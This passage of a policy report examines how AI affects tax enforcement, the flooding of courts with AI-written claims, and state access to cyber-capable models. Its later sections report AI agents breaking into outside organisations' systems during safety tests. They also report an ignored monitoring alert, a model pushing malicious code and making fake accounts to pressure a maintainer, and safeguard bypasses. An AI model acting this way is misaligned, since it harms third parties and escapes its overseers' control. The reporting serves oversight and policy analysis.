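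*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* says tax-minimisation schemes cost the US government over $600 billion a year. The IRS document it cites estimates the whole tax gap, which is the difference between what people owe and what they pay. Most of that gap comes from people reporting too little tax on their returns, so the schemes probably cost much less. A successful legal strategy doesn't add to the tax gap, because the taxpayer never owed the money.

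Tax agencies could use the same ability to find loopholes and close them early. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 strategies with IRS researchers but published only five, partly because they didn't want to help people who want to use AI to avoid tax.

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, built a prototype that lawmakers could use to find loopholes. They translated selected tax and company laws into code and had a program explore ways for a multinational to set up subsidiaries and license a patent between them. The program compared structures that did the same business in the same countries, so large differences in profit after tax pointed to a loophole. The most profitable structures relied on two Dutch provisions covering low-tax places such as Bermuda. Companies had used these provisions in a real scheme, the "Double Irish with the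 Dutch Sandwich", that saved them billions of dollars. But the researchers built their example around that scheme, so the program rediscovered a known loophole.

Tax avoiders have some advantages. An adviser needs only one strategy that works for one client, while a tax agency has to consider every plausible strategy. Models that accept a third or more of the flawed strategies would give the agency many false leads. The adviser can also use a loophole immediately, whereas the government often needs new regulations or a new law to close it. If a strategy is plausible but legally invalid, the taxpayer still keeps the money unless the agency audits her.

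### Choosing whom to audit

AI can help an agency target its limited number of audits. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* reports large gains in two countries. In Italy, replacing the least productive 10% of audits with cases chosen by an algorithm raised detected evasion by 38%. This figure is probably an estimate from past audits rather than a field trial, so it assumes that officials would carry out the audits the algorithm recommends. In Paraguay, customs officers found fraud in 18% of the shipments they inspected. Results for a new risk algorithm suggest that this rate would rise to 73%, with about 70% fewer full inspections. Officers would then find about 22 cases of fraud in 30 inspections, compared with 18 in 100 under the old system.

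Agencies do not always act on what an algorithm finds. In one Indian state, machine learning accurately identified "ghost firms", which exist only on paper and sell fake invoices, but tax collection did not rise significantly. Audit teams lacked the time and procedures to follow up, much as in the fraud case that Bullock and colleagues describe.

A study in Senegal compared audits chosen by an algorithm with audits chosen by inspectors. Inspectors were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out a full audit if the algorithm had chosen it. The audits they chose themselves uncovered larger amounts of evasion, so their reluctance may have been partly justified. Experienced inspectors may know things about local firms that are missing from the data.

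Follow-up is easier when the evidence is clear and officials only have to ask for the money. Ecuador's tax authority identified companies that had used fake suppliers to claim deductions. Within three months, the companies had paid $20.6 million in back taxes, an increase of 81%.

Even a good algorithm can become less accurate over time. Taxpayers may change their behaviour once they work out what triggers an audit, and an algorithm trained only on past audits will tend to repeat the inspectors' biases. The International Growth Centre recommends random audits to reduce this bias. They show the agency what it is missing among taxpayers the algorithm rates as low-risk.

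### The US tax agency

The IRS has quickly expanded its use of AI, from 10 listed uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of the 126, 43 concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. Typically, the AI gives a return a risk score or recommends an audit, and an official decides what to do. By September 2026 the agency had hundreds of uses and had not assessed the risks of some of them, as Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*.

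Over the same period, the IRS gained and then lost thousands of enforcement staff. The figures below come from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), as reported in Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). They cover US fiscal years, which end in September. Total receipts for 2023 and 2024 are approximate.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
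| Examination and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Partnership audits started | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1bn | $10.0bn | $6.5bn |
| All enforcement revenue | $86.1bn | $98.7bn | $93.8bn |
| Total tax receipts | $4.7tn | $5.1tn | $5.3tn |

By 10 January 2026, the number of examination and collection staff had fallen further, to 17,517, 36% below the level at the end of fiscal 2024. Audit revenue fell 35% in fiscal 2025, although total receipts reached a record.

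Record tax collections are weak evidence of how well tax law is enforced, because the total isn't adjusted for inflation and most Americans pay without an audit, since their employers report and withhold the tax. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* attributes most of the growth since 2023 to individual income tax, which rose by 17%.

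Third-party reporting also made part of the enforcement system more resilient. An automated IRS programme compares tax returns with reports from employers, banks and brokers. It brought in $3.9 billion in 2025, compared with $4 billion in 2023. But the programme can only check returns against what others report, and some of the most complicated returns come from partnerships and wealthy people. Audits of people reporting more than $400,000 in income fell by 27% in 2025.

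Staff cuts explain much of the decline in audits. Officials in the division for small businesses and the self-employed told TIGTA that they had paused new audits from March 2025 until the end of the fiscal year because they did not know what resources they would have. TIGTA's *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026) also attributes most of the decrease in that division's compliance work to changes in the workforce and the allocation of resources.

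Those cuts were political decisions. The Trump administration offered employees incentives to resign as part of wider cuts to the federal workforce. Since 2023, Congress has also taken back $53 billion of the nearly $80 billion it gave the IRS in 2022. Earlier cuts, mostly made before modern AI models existed, reduced the agency's budget by 23% after inflation between 2010 and 2021.

Some of the decline began before the 2025 cuts. New partnership audits fell by two-thirds in fiscal 2024, partly because of a reorganisation and delays in training, even though the agency was still hiring. The extra tax that auditors proposed also fell that year. Audits can take years to finish, and TIGTA expects the effect of the lost staff on revenue to become "more apparent over time".

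The IRS unit that collects overdue tax by phone and letter brought in more money with fewer staff in 2025, but this is weak evidence that AI made up for the missing employees. The unit collected $14.1 billion with 2,857 employees, compared with $12.7 billion and 4,828 employees the year before, so revenue per employee rose by 88%. TIGTA warns against reading this as a gain in productivity. The IRS had restarted automated payment notices that it paused during the pandemic, and it counted its staff at the end of the year, after many of those who had helped collect the money had left.

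The cuts also weakened the agency's ability to use AI. Its research unit lost 63 people who worked on AI at least part of the time, about a tenth of its staff. A separate team in the technology office lost half its members and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 AI projects. Losing auditors can also make AI less useful. Officials told GAO that the agency might not deploy a model that prioritises returns for audit, because it might have nobody to do the audits. They also expected that, with fewer audits, they would have too little data to train new models or update existing ones.

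IRS leaders are more optimistic. The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, told Congress that technology was helping it target audits more efficiently (Michigan Public, *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?*, 2026). By October 2026 he was calling for an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, 2026). The agency had hired more than 4,000 people that year, but its headcount had barely changed. AI could still weaken enforcement indirectly if governments cut auditors because they expect software to replace them. That probably doesn't explain the 2025 cuts, though, since an agency that planned to replace auditors with AI would have had good reason to keep its AI specialists.

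### Separating the effect of AI from the effect of budgets

American audits fell in absolute terms, and the evidence points mainly to political decisions as the cause. The figures don't show whether AI would help or harm a tax agency that kept its staff. To find out, an agency could randomly assign similar cases to AI selection and to experienced inspectors, then compare how much money each method brought in per hour of staff time. It should count the money collected after appeals, because courts may reject even large assessments. TIGTA (2025) planned to review whether the IRS was using technology to improve its audit and collection work. Such a review may be difficult, since over a quarter of the entries in the IRS's AI inventory did not explain how the project would benefit the agency.

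Governments would need regular random audits to test whether AI helps taxpayers more than collectors. If the number of auditors and the reporting rules stay the same, evasion should fall if AI helps the agency more and rise if it helps evaders more. The most useful figures would cover income that no third party reports, where people can cheat most easily. Avoidance is harder to measure because a random audit may find nothing wrong with a legal strategy. Researchers could rerun Shelter Check on current models to see what advisers can now do, and governments could require advisers to disclose the new strategies they sell.

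If the IRS's headcount stays flat while its use of AI grows, the agency will provide a rough test of whether AI can do some of the work of the people who left. A recovery in audits of partnerships and wealthy taxpayers, without more auditors, would be much better evidence of this than a rise in total enforcement revenue. Total revenue is the wrong measure because 87% of it in 2025 came from collecting tax that the agency already knew people owed. Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose by 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, but that rise may have nothing to do with better audits.

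## Can agencies and courts cope with AI-written submissions?

Many courts and public offices have to deal with everyone who writes to them, unlike tax agencies, which choose whom to audit. The effort of writing used to keep the number of submissions manageable. Someone who disagreed with a benefits decision had to find the relevant rule, understand it and write an argument, and many people gave up. A chatbot can now do most of that work in minutes.

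### Why effort protected public services

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service, caused by AI tools and large enough to strain the service. In the paper's model, people submit a request when the benefit they expect outweighs the burden of making it. That burden consists of learning the rules, filling in forms, meeting deadlines and coping with the stress of dealing with officials. AI can reduce all of these. Even without AI, demand for public services often rises when they become easier to use. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

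An agency or court may receive more requests, longer and more complicated ones, or both. If a court receives 20% more claims and each takes 30% longer to handle, its workload rises by 56%, because the effects multiply. The remedies also differ, because limiting the number of claims per person does not make each claim shorter. German social courts have received some letters of more than 4,000 pages.

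Extra demand can be legitimate. Governments often budget on the assumption that some people who are entitled to a benefit will never claim it, so a service can come under strain just because more of those people apply.

### Searching for cases in twelve countries

Schmitz and colleagues looked for flooding in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, including health, tax and immigration. They used a language model with web search to list 2,288 services that might be affected, then used further model calls to research and criticise the candidates. A human reviewer made the final decisions. To qualify, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI.

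Only 84 cases, in 11 jurisdictions, met all three criteria. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them (69%), and only outside sources did so in the other 26. In 87% of cases, people used AI to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. The study found no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. Requests became more complex in 90% of cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. Courts and legal services accounted for 19 cases, and complaints to regulators for 10.

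This design cannot show that AI caused any of the surges, as Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and in some of those, volume was rising before ChatGPT came out in 2022. They argue that any other explanation would require officials in many places to have made the same mistake independently. But the search kept only cases in which someone blamed AI, and officials may have got the idea from the same news stories. Because the search excluded surges that nobody traced to AI, flooding could also be more common than the dataset suggests.

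They conclude that the strain so far has been modest, and they do not think a flood of AI-written submissions poses a severe operational risk to governments. They consider a service most exposed if a successful claim is worth money and the difficulty of applying used to keep the number of claims down. Courts and tax offices often fit that description.

### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance. Claimants pay no court fees and do not need a lawyer. Urgent applications to the court in Duisburg rose 53%, from 705 in 2024 to 1,080 in 2025, according to Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026). The court attributes much of the rise to AI. Many applicants had no lawyer, and judges regularly found invented rulings in very long submissions. Schmitz and colleagues mention a 55% rise in caseload at some German social courts,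 but Duisburg saw a rise of that size only in urgent applications, which make up a tenth of new cases.

The court completed 8% fewer cases in 2025, but much of this apparent absolute erosion reflects a 6% drop in the number of judges, measured in full-time posts. Cases completed per judge fell by only 2%. Lawsuits took 13.65 months on average, down from 14.8.

The table adds figures from Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026) and Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). Duisburg is in North Rhine-Westphalia, so the last row also includes its lawsuits.

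| New cases | 2016 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duisburg, all cases | 13,343 | 9,570 | 10,850 | +13% |
| Hesse, all cases | 23,289 | 17,067 | 20,330 | +19% |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, lawsuits only | 80,052 | 60,671 | 66,308 | +9% |

All three totals were still below their 2016 levels. Growth then accelerated in Hesse, whose social courts received 6,138 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 46% more than a year earlier. Four quarters at that level would total about 24,600 cases, more than in 2016.

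The rise in cases may have causes other than AI. The president of Hesse's higher social court links it to the weak economy and living costs, and blames AI mainly for making each case more work. Sell (2026) reports in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* that urgent applications against jobcentres, which pay basic income support, rose by 125% across Germany in the first seven months of 2026. Sell discusses an expert study that suggests growing hardship as one reason. Stricter benefit rules took effect only in July, so they can explain little of that rise. The timing also leaves AI's role unclear. Free chatbots appeared in late 2022, but Duisburg's surge began in mid-2025, perhaps because people took time to start using them to write submissions.

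The German government told parliament in May 2026 that it had no reliable figures showing an increase in AI-written submissions (Bundesregierung, *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz*, 2026).

Many people who challenge a jobcentre are right to do so. About a third of the lawsuits that ended in 2025 led to at least a partial correction, and administrative errors explained about half of the successful objections. Most of these disputes probably began before the surge, so the newer claims may be weaker.

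### Americans without lawyers

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share involving people without a lawyer stayed at around 11% for two decades, then reached 16.8% in 2025. It grew in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where a complaint mainly needs a well-organised account of the facts, but not in patent or securities fraud cases, which take more expertise. People without lawyers filed about 23,000 new lawsuits a year between 2005 and 2022, and 41,490 in 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

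These cases also created more work for the courts. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which record steps such as motions, responses and orders. By mid-2025, the total number of entries made in the first 180 days of self-represented cases was 158% above its average before AI. They also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 filed before capable chatbots existed and 18% of those filed in early 2026.

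Shah and Levy do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect. Everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time, so there is no comparison group. Detection software can provide evidence that a litigant used AI, but not that she would not have filed without it. Critics make similar points in Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* and in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. One critic told MLex that economic trouble could also explain the rise, since self-represented filings grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013.

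The recent increase is much larger, though. The 2025 total was about 80% above the earlier average, and the self-represented share of cases barely changed during the Great Recession. A second study, *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise that persisted after adjusting for earlier trends. AI probably explains part of the increase, but nobody has shown how much.

### Fees, limits and redesign

Governments responded explicitly to flooding in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues found. In 14 cases, they made requests harder or more expensive to submit. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. These measures are quick to introduce and usually work, but they shut out people with little money or confidence.

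Germany may soon start charging applicants for urgent cases in its social courts. *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the justice ministers of the German states decided in November 2026 to look into such a fee. Their resolutions are not binding.

A flat fee deters small claims more than weak ones. Suppose a court charges €50. A woman with a 40% chance of winning €100 towards her heating expects to gain €40, so she doesn't apply. A man with a 5% chance of winning €5,000 expects to gain €250, so he still applies. Refunding the fee to winners would cut the woman's expected cost to €30 and make applying worthwhile, but she would still have to find €50 first. Hesse's higher social court suggests charging fees and offering legal aid to those who cannot pay, as other German courts do. Officials would then have to check applications for aid, which would use up some of the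 time the fee saved. Fees also have limits as a deterrent. Self-represented lawsuits rose in American federal courts despite a $405 filing fee, although poor litigants can ask for a waiver.

Fees do little to shorten submissions, but a page limit would help. It would probably exclude fewer people than fees do, because they can have a chatbot cut a long draft to fit.

Redesigning a service can reduce the strain without turning people away. An agency could replace open text boxes with structured forms, verify each applicant's identity, or pay some benefits without requiring an application. Such changes often require new laws and can take years. Schmitz and colleagues counted 13 cases of redesign, all of them small, such as a South Korean service for checking whether a court case number is genuine.

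In 21 cases, governments introduced AI tools of their own, mostly for a single step. The higher social court in Hesse wants software that summarises long submissions and checks whether the rulings they cite exist. Checking citations is fairly safe to automate, but summarising is riskier because a summary might leave out the one good argument in a long submission. The EU's AI Act generally treats AI that helps judges reach decisions as high-risk, so courts that use AI to cope with AI-written claims will have to comply with AI rules themselves.

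More staff would also help, and whether to hire them is a political choice. In Hesse, officials had been discussing job cuts in the courts because caseloads had fallen for years. In the United States, only Congress can create more federal judgeships.

### Could a company bury its regulator in paper?

An AI regulator could face a flood of complaints from the public, for instance through the AI Office's online complaint tool, and it may not be allowed to reject them. In Austria, one person sent the data-protection authority 77 complaints in about 20 months, and the authority refused to act on one of them because it considered the person's complaints excessive. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in January 2025 that a large number of complaints did not by itself justify a refusal. The court said the authority had to show that the person was acting abusively, and that governments had to give such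 authorities the resources to deal with complaints.

Companies could also send a regulator more documents, objections and appeals than it can handle, as they could long before AI. The US government sued IBM in 1969 for monopolising the computer market and dropped the case in 1982, after a trial of more than six years. The Church of Scientology and its members brought more than 2,000 lawsuits against the US tax agency, which granted the church a tax exemption in 1993 as part of a settlement that ended the lawsuits. The lawsuits may not have been the reason for the exemption.

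The effort of writing submissions never protected regulators from rich opponents, who could pay lawyers to do it. A developer facing a €900 million fine can afford a hundred lawyers whether or not AI makes their work cheaper. AI therefore changes less for such a company, at least in its most important cases, than for someone disputing a benefits decision.

For small penalties, such as the $1 million maximum under California's S.B. 53, lower legal costs could change whether a company contests the fine at all. If contesting a $1 million fine costs $2 million, a company that cares only about money will pay the fine. If AI cuts that cost to $200,000, the company will contest the fine whenever it has more than a 20% chance of winning. A regulator that used to settle minor cases quickly might then have to fight them.

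Longer cases also weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, the regulator had a 12.5% chance of imposing a fine, just above the 10% needed to deter the breach. If lengthy filings doubled the work in each case and the regulator could pursue only half the breaches it detected, that chance would fall to 6.25%, and the breach would be profitable. This would be relative erosion even if the regulator kept all its staff.

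Regulators have some defences. They deal with a small number of frontier developers, and they can use AI to read what those companies send. Courts can limit the length of arguments. The EU's General Court, for example, normally allows 50 pages for an application. The AI Act also lets the Commission fine a provider for supplying incorrect or misleading information, although a company could still hide important facts in a very large volume of accurate material.

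There is no public evidence that an AI company has overwhelmed a regulator with lawful filings. Schmitz and colleagues describe no such case, but they were looking for surges in requests from the public. The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, so companies have had little time to try this.

### Measuring the strain

Courts and agencies need to know how much staff time each case takes, but they mostly just count cases. They could record staff time for a random sample and ask applicants whether they used AI, promising that the answer would not affect the result. To estimate AI's effect, researchers could compare similar services that differ in how easily AI can help, such as one that accepts free text and another that uses a short form. If AI is increasing demand, demand should grow faster where people can submit free text. Success rates would help show whether the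 additional claims have merit. If they stay the same as numbers grow, the effort that filing used to take was deterring people with good claims as well as bad ones.

AI regulators could publish how many staff hours, pages and appeals each case involved once it closes. Comparing AI developers with companies of similar size in other industries would show whether developers are unusually hard to regulate. If hours per case kept rising after a regulator adopted good AI tools, that would be evidence that companies were gaining more from AI than the regulator was.

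## Who holds the cyber capability that enforcement depends on?

An AI regulator needs cybersecurity skills to test whether a model can break into a network. It also needs secure systems, since its files may include a developer's source code and unpublished test results. A few companies now own the best AI for this work, and they mostly decide who may use it. The US government had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it tried to keep control of strong encryption.

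### The encryption dispute

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. From 1992, officials readily approved mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and the 40-bit limit left few enough for computers to try them all. In 1997 a graduate student did this in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations.

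The Clinton administration also tried to build government access into the technology. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while disabling the government's access. The government dropped the chip within a few years.

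The export rules lasted longer. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The court had decided to rehear the case when the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, allowing companies to export strong encryption to most countries after a technical review. Software firms had also lobbied hard for the change, because foreign rivals were selling encryption that they were not allowed to export.

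The state lost its ability to keep strong encryption scarce, but investigators found other ways to get evidence. A 1994 law already required phone companies to make their networks easy to tap. Police also demanded records from service providers, seized devices and hacked suspects. The US courts' annual wiretap reports show no cases of encryption stopping officials from reading messages until 2012, when there were only four. The problem grew once phones and messaging apps began encrypting data by default. In 2016 the FBI dropped a court case against Apple over a locked iPhone after paying an outside company to break into it. Such methods work against chosen suspects but cost far more per person than an ordinary wiretap.

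### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to organisations it chose, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before similar models spread. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the first group at roughly 50 partners. In June the company added about 150 more, including operators of power, water and health systems.

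Some parts of the US government got access to Anthropic's Mythos model before others. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using it in April, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly evaluating it, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). But CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian federal networks, did not have it. The Trump administration had spent the previous year reducing CISA's capacity, though Axios could not establish whether that explained the delay. CISA later began using Mythos, according to the security company Paubox.

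Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the White House sought wider access to Mythos at a meeting with Anthropic in April. The administration also tried to influence who else got the model, and opposed a plan to add about 70 companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic's larger expansion in June followed several weeks of work with the government and other partners. By 30 November, verified security teams across the US public sector could use a newer version, Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026).

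Outside the United States, Britain got the best access. Anthropic let the UK AI Security Institute test the model while ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, was still negotiating its terms, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. One issue was how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems when European bodies used the model. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that ENISA began testing Mythos 5, a later version, only in September, five months after the first announcement. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. Competition may have helped the agency get access, because OpenAI had been offering the European Commission access to a new model since May.

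There is no public evidence that any state compelled Anthropic to provide access. Thirty members of the European Parliament had pressed for access, and the Commission's legal power to demand it had just taken effect, but the Commission has not said whether either led to the agreement. That power is meant for checking compliance with the AI Act, so a cyber security agency that wanted to use a model to protect hospitals would probably still have to ask the developer for access.

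### The power to switch a model off

The US government did use compulsion to restrict access in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government was reacting to a reported method of bypassing the models' safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said it had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government and the British institute before launch. Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions two weeks later and ended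 the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had agreed to strengthen safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026).

This worked much faster than the encryption controls because the models ran on Anthropic's servers, so officials in 2026 only had to write to one company. In the 1990s they had to stop people from copying a program. The legal basis was less secure. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had published three opinions since 2009 treating remote use of software as outside export control. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote use. A customer with employees in Canada sued, so the courts could have limited the government's authority, as they did in Bernstein's case.

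The order also affected other governments, which had no such control. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA lost the access Anthropic had agreed to give it, while some early users, including Dragos and Cisco, kept the older preview. A European regulator that relies on an American model could therefore lose access because of a decision in Washington, even if it had no dispute with the developer.

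### What a state can measure

The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government body can measure advanced cyber capability. It tests models on simulated company networks, and in April Mythos Preview became the first to take over a small, weakly defended one. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over the hardest network in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never taken it over. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

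These results are useful to a regulator because they can confirm or contradict a company's own assessment. OpenAI had given both models its "Critical" rating for cyber risk, and the institute said the result supported that rating. But the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The results therefore measure what the models can do against an undefended target and do not predict how often they would break into a ministry's network.

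The institute ran these tests with the models' safeguards off, which normally requires the developer's help. Britain therefore depends on developers for the models, although it built the expertise and test networks itself. Testing can also cause harm. In a July test by the institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted, but a regulator that tests dangerous models will need to be as careful as the companies it supervises.

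### Who noticed when agents attacked outsiders

AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during safety tests the companies ran in 2026. These incidents show how quickly and from whom a state might learn of such a failure.

The intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, ran from 11 to 13 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it detected the attack itself, with the help of AI, and reported it to law enforcement. It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI staff found the evidence in their logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, according to Paganini's summary of Reuters' reporting, *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected* (2026). OpenAI publicly identified itself on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion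 began.

OpenAI (2026) said its own security team discovered the unusual activity, but Reuters' sources said this happened only after the FBI knew about the attack. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them. OpenAI's later technical report makes the delay look worse. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, and the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and got into a customer's account at another company, Modal Labs.

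Anthropic then reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything, so some of this activity may have gone undetected for about three months.

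In their first accounts, neither developer described reporting its agents' attacks to an authority, and the law may not have required them to. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the incident also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI's case arguably did not qualify, and they point out that a government would often need a report to find out whether an incident qualified.

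Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, about six weeks after the intrusion, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. The European Commission, by contrast, did not yet have its enforcement powers at the time of the attack (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The incidents are a problem for any regulator that relies on companies to report. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes that the records needed to work out what happened may belong to the party that caused the harm, which may not look at them unless something prompts it. Hugging Face's detection of the attack prompted OpenAI to check its records, and OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to do the same. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the authorities might not have learned of either company's incidents until much later. But Anthropic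 found and published its cases within about a week once it looked, which suggests that a duty to review test records regularly would take little work and reveal a lot.

### Criminals and public bodies

A company can choose its customers only while nobody else has a similar model. Epoch AI's October estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), implies that this lasts six to seven months. If that holds for Mythos Preview, a model of similar ability that anyone could download was due in October or November 2026. GPT-6 Astra was released in September, so a downloadable equivalent would follow in March or April 2027. These dates are rough because the gap varies from model to model.

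Some criminals already use frontier AI in cyberattacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including government bodies and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic could ban that criminal's account, but an attacker using an open-weight model has no account to ban. Police can still try to trace the ransom in such cases.

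Public bodies were frequent targets before the latest models appeared. ENISA's *Threat Landscape 2025* analysed 4,875 incidents in the year to June 2025, and public administration accounted for 38% of those in the EU, more than any other sector. Most incidents across all sectors were attempts by activists to overwhelm a website with traffic, and very few of these disrupted a service. The number of incidents can therefore rise a lot without much harm to the state.

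*Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by Britain's National Audit Office, found that one in three government cyber security jobs was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. Departments also had at least 228 outdated IT systems and did not know how vulnerable these were to attack. Both problems are older than Mythos, and governments could have spent more on fixing them. AI makes the neglect more dangerous if it helps attackers find weaknesses that used to take rare skill to discover.

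### Does defence gain as much as attack?

Defenders have had a good start. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and Hugging Face used AI to analyse over 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Defenders can also search their own source code, which outside attackers usually cannot see.

But a flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now disclosing, verifying and patching flaws, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. In 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

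Suppose an agency's systems have 1,000 serious flaws and its staff can repair 100 a month. With a head start of six and a half months, they repair 650 before criminals get a similar model, which leaves 350. If an attacker has a 1% chance of successfully exploiting each remaining flaw, the probability that at least one attempt works is

1 − 0.99^350 = 97%.

The head start hardly helps, because the probability would have been almost 100% without any repairs. If the staff repaired 145 flaws a month instead, only about 58 would remain and the probability would fall to 44%. The last few hundred repairs lower the probability much more than the first few hundred. Real attacks are more complicated, since flaws are not independent and a defender may catch an intruder before they do any damage. Still, the example shows why an agency with vacant posts and old systems may gain little from a tool that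 finds flaws faster than its staff can fix them.

Ordinary precautions would help too. The Claude models got into other organisations' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), Microsoft's David Weston likewise argued that federal agencies should still rely mainly on basic security practices. Because these basics matter so much, well-run organisations gain an advantage over badly run ones more than attackers gain one over defenders. Large technology companies will probably become safer, while small public bodies with few specialists fall behind, at least until suppliers repair their software.

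Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. A public agency might have the same trouble in an emergency unless it had arranged special access beforehand.

### Buying, borrowing and building

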